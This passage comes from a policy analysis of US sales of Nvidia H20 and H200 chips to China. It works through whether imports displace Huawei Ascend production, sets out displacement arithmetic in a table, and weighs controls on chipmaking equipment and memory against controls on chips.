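The effect of selling chips also depends on whether Chinese buyers expect the sales to continue. Brookings describes American policy on the H20 as seesawing. A Chinese company that has watched Washington block, license and replace a chip within a year would be foolish to depend on the next one, so it will keep investing in Ascend as insurance. Brookings recommends a steady supply of good American chips that buyers can count on. The US has not had such a policy since 2022, and its effects on Huawei's factories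 and software would take years to appear.

The years before the controls are closer to a test of whether American sales hold back Chinese chip makers. Until 2022, Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip, and Huawei sold few AI chips. But Huawei would have struggled even without competition from Nvidia, because in 2020 the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC, which made Huawei's only advanced AI chip.

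Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that its officials think imports can hold back Chinese chip makers. But the way they restrict the chips makes it hard for the United States to hurt Huawei through sales. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let companies buy H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. Huawei's chips are worst at training and best at running models, so Beijing was admitting Nvidia chips where Huawei was weakest. As long as Beijing decides how many chips come in and what companies use them for, imports will mostly add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it.

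### The arithmetic of displacement

The effect of sales on China's computing power in a given year is

net gain = imported computing power − domestic production that the imports displace

McGuire considers what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. At a TPP of 15,832 each, they would add up to 47.5 billion, or about 9 percent of the computing power that he expected Nvidia to produce that year. In his high case, Huawei makes 20.7 billion, or 4 percent. The two extremes are that the imports displace none of Huawei's production and that they displace all of it:

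| Total TPP, in billions | No displacement | Complete displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Huawei's remaining production | 20.7 | 0 |
| China's total | 68.2 | 47.5 |
| **Net gain compared with no imports** | **47.5** | **26.8** |
| China's total as a multiple of Huawei's output alone | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Even if Huawei made no AI chips that year, China would still gain the equivalent of 1.7 million H200s. Huawei can't lose more production than it has, so any imports beyond its total output must leave China with more computing power. That threshold is 1.3 million H200s in McGuire's high case and about 880,000 using Epoch AI's lower estimate of Huawei's actual 2026 output.

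Whether American chips displace Chinese ones matters more when sales are smaller. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, they could add computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output, or they could displace that much Huawei production and add nothing to China's total. The first outcome is much more likely at present because Huawei sells everything it makes.

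Selling three million H200s was an extreme scenario. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $90 billion, well above Huang's $50 billion estimate of the whole market. The rule that BIS issued a month after McGuire's article would also have forbidden the sales unless Nvidia had already shipped six million H200s to American customers, about as many as all the AI chips it makes in a year. But the scenario shows how much unrestricted sales could matter. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company enough for a data centre 2.7 times as powerful as the largest in operation when McGuire wrote.

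Supporters of sales could answer that one year is too short, because they expect the damage to Huawei to build up. If Nvidia made only the 2026 sale, China would end 2027 with no more computing power than it would have had otherwise only if that sale eliminated 90 percent of Huawei's 2026 and 2027 output in McGuire's high case. Over a longer period, a smaller percentage cut would be enough. If Huawei's output would otherwise grow by 50 percent a year after 2027, cutting its total output for 2028 to 2030 by about a fifth would cancel the gain from the H200s.

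Selling American chips could hold back China's chip makers, though nobody has shown that it would. The timing also favours China, which would get the extra computing power before any harm to its chip makers. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a chip that arrives in 2026 is worth far more to a developer than the same chip in 2029.

Huawei might keep making the chips that American sales displace. McGuire points out that if Chinese companies could fill their data centres at home with H200s, China would be free to export Ascends or build subsidised data centres abroad. American sales to China would then help Huawei compete in the countries where Brookings and Huang want American technology to prevail.

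### Controlling machines instead of chips

ITIF would allow more chip sales to China while keeping tight limits on the machines for making chips, especially extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems. It argues, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It praises the Biden administration for persuading Japan and the Netherlands to join in, though it acknowledges the cost to American and allied toolmakers. Combined with Brookings' proposal to hold back only the best chips, this is a middle position between free trade and the full controls. The January 2026 rule on the H200 moved American policy towards that position.

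The comparison with a fishing rod is a good one because equipment keeps producing chips, while an H200 adds its computing power only once and newer chips soon overtake it. If SMIC got enough equipment to process another 1,000 wafers a month, and had enough memory, it would make about 240,000 working chips a year at the yields estimated earlier for the Ascend 950. Those chips would have the computing power of 120,000 H200s. Over five years, the equipment would give China the computing power of 600,000 H200s, as many as are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and it would keep producing more after that.

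Memory complicates the distinction between machines and chips, because the ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China doesn't cover the six stacks inside each H200. Three million H200s would carry 18 million stacks, about 12 times what Chinese factories seem to have made in 2026. China couldn't easily reuse those stacks in Huawei's Ascend chips, but it would still get much of the benefit that the ban is meant to deny.

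The middle position also depends on two assumptions about Chinese factories that are hard to reconcile. Limits on machines work only if the factories can't expand or improve much without foreign equipment. But American chips take business from Huawei only if those factories can make more chips than Huawei would sell while competing with Nvidia. If the limits work, Huawei stays short of chips, and each H200 adds to China's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. If they fail, American chips may displace Huawei's, but the United States has lost the protection that was supposed to make the sales safe.

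Someone could still favour both policies because older chips pose little danger or because keeping Chinese developers on CUDA is worth the drawbacks. The choice of chip then matters a great deal. Three million H20s would have about a third of the arithmetic power of Huawei's 2026 output in McGuire's high case, so they would help little with training. They would also have three times the memory bandwidth of everything Huawei is estimated to have made that year, so they would compete directly with Huawei's chips in running finished models. The H20 therefore suits this middle position better than the H200 does, but China refused the H20.

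The case for selling could improve with time. If Chinese memory production grows as SemiAnalysis expects, Huawei may have chips to spare by the end of the decade, and American sales could then displace some of them. But by then Huawei should be selling the 960DT, which roughly matches the H200's arithmetic speed and has twice its memory bandwidth, so the United States would have to offer something considerably better than an H200 to take customers from Huawei.
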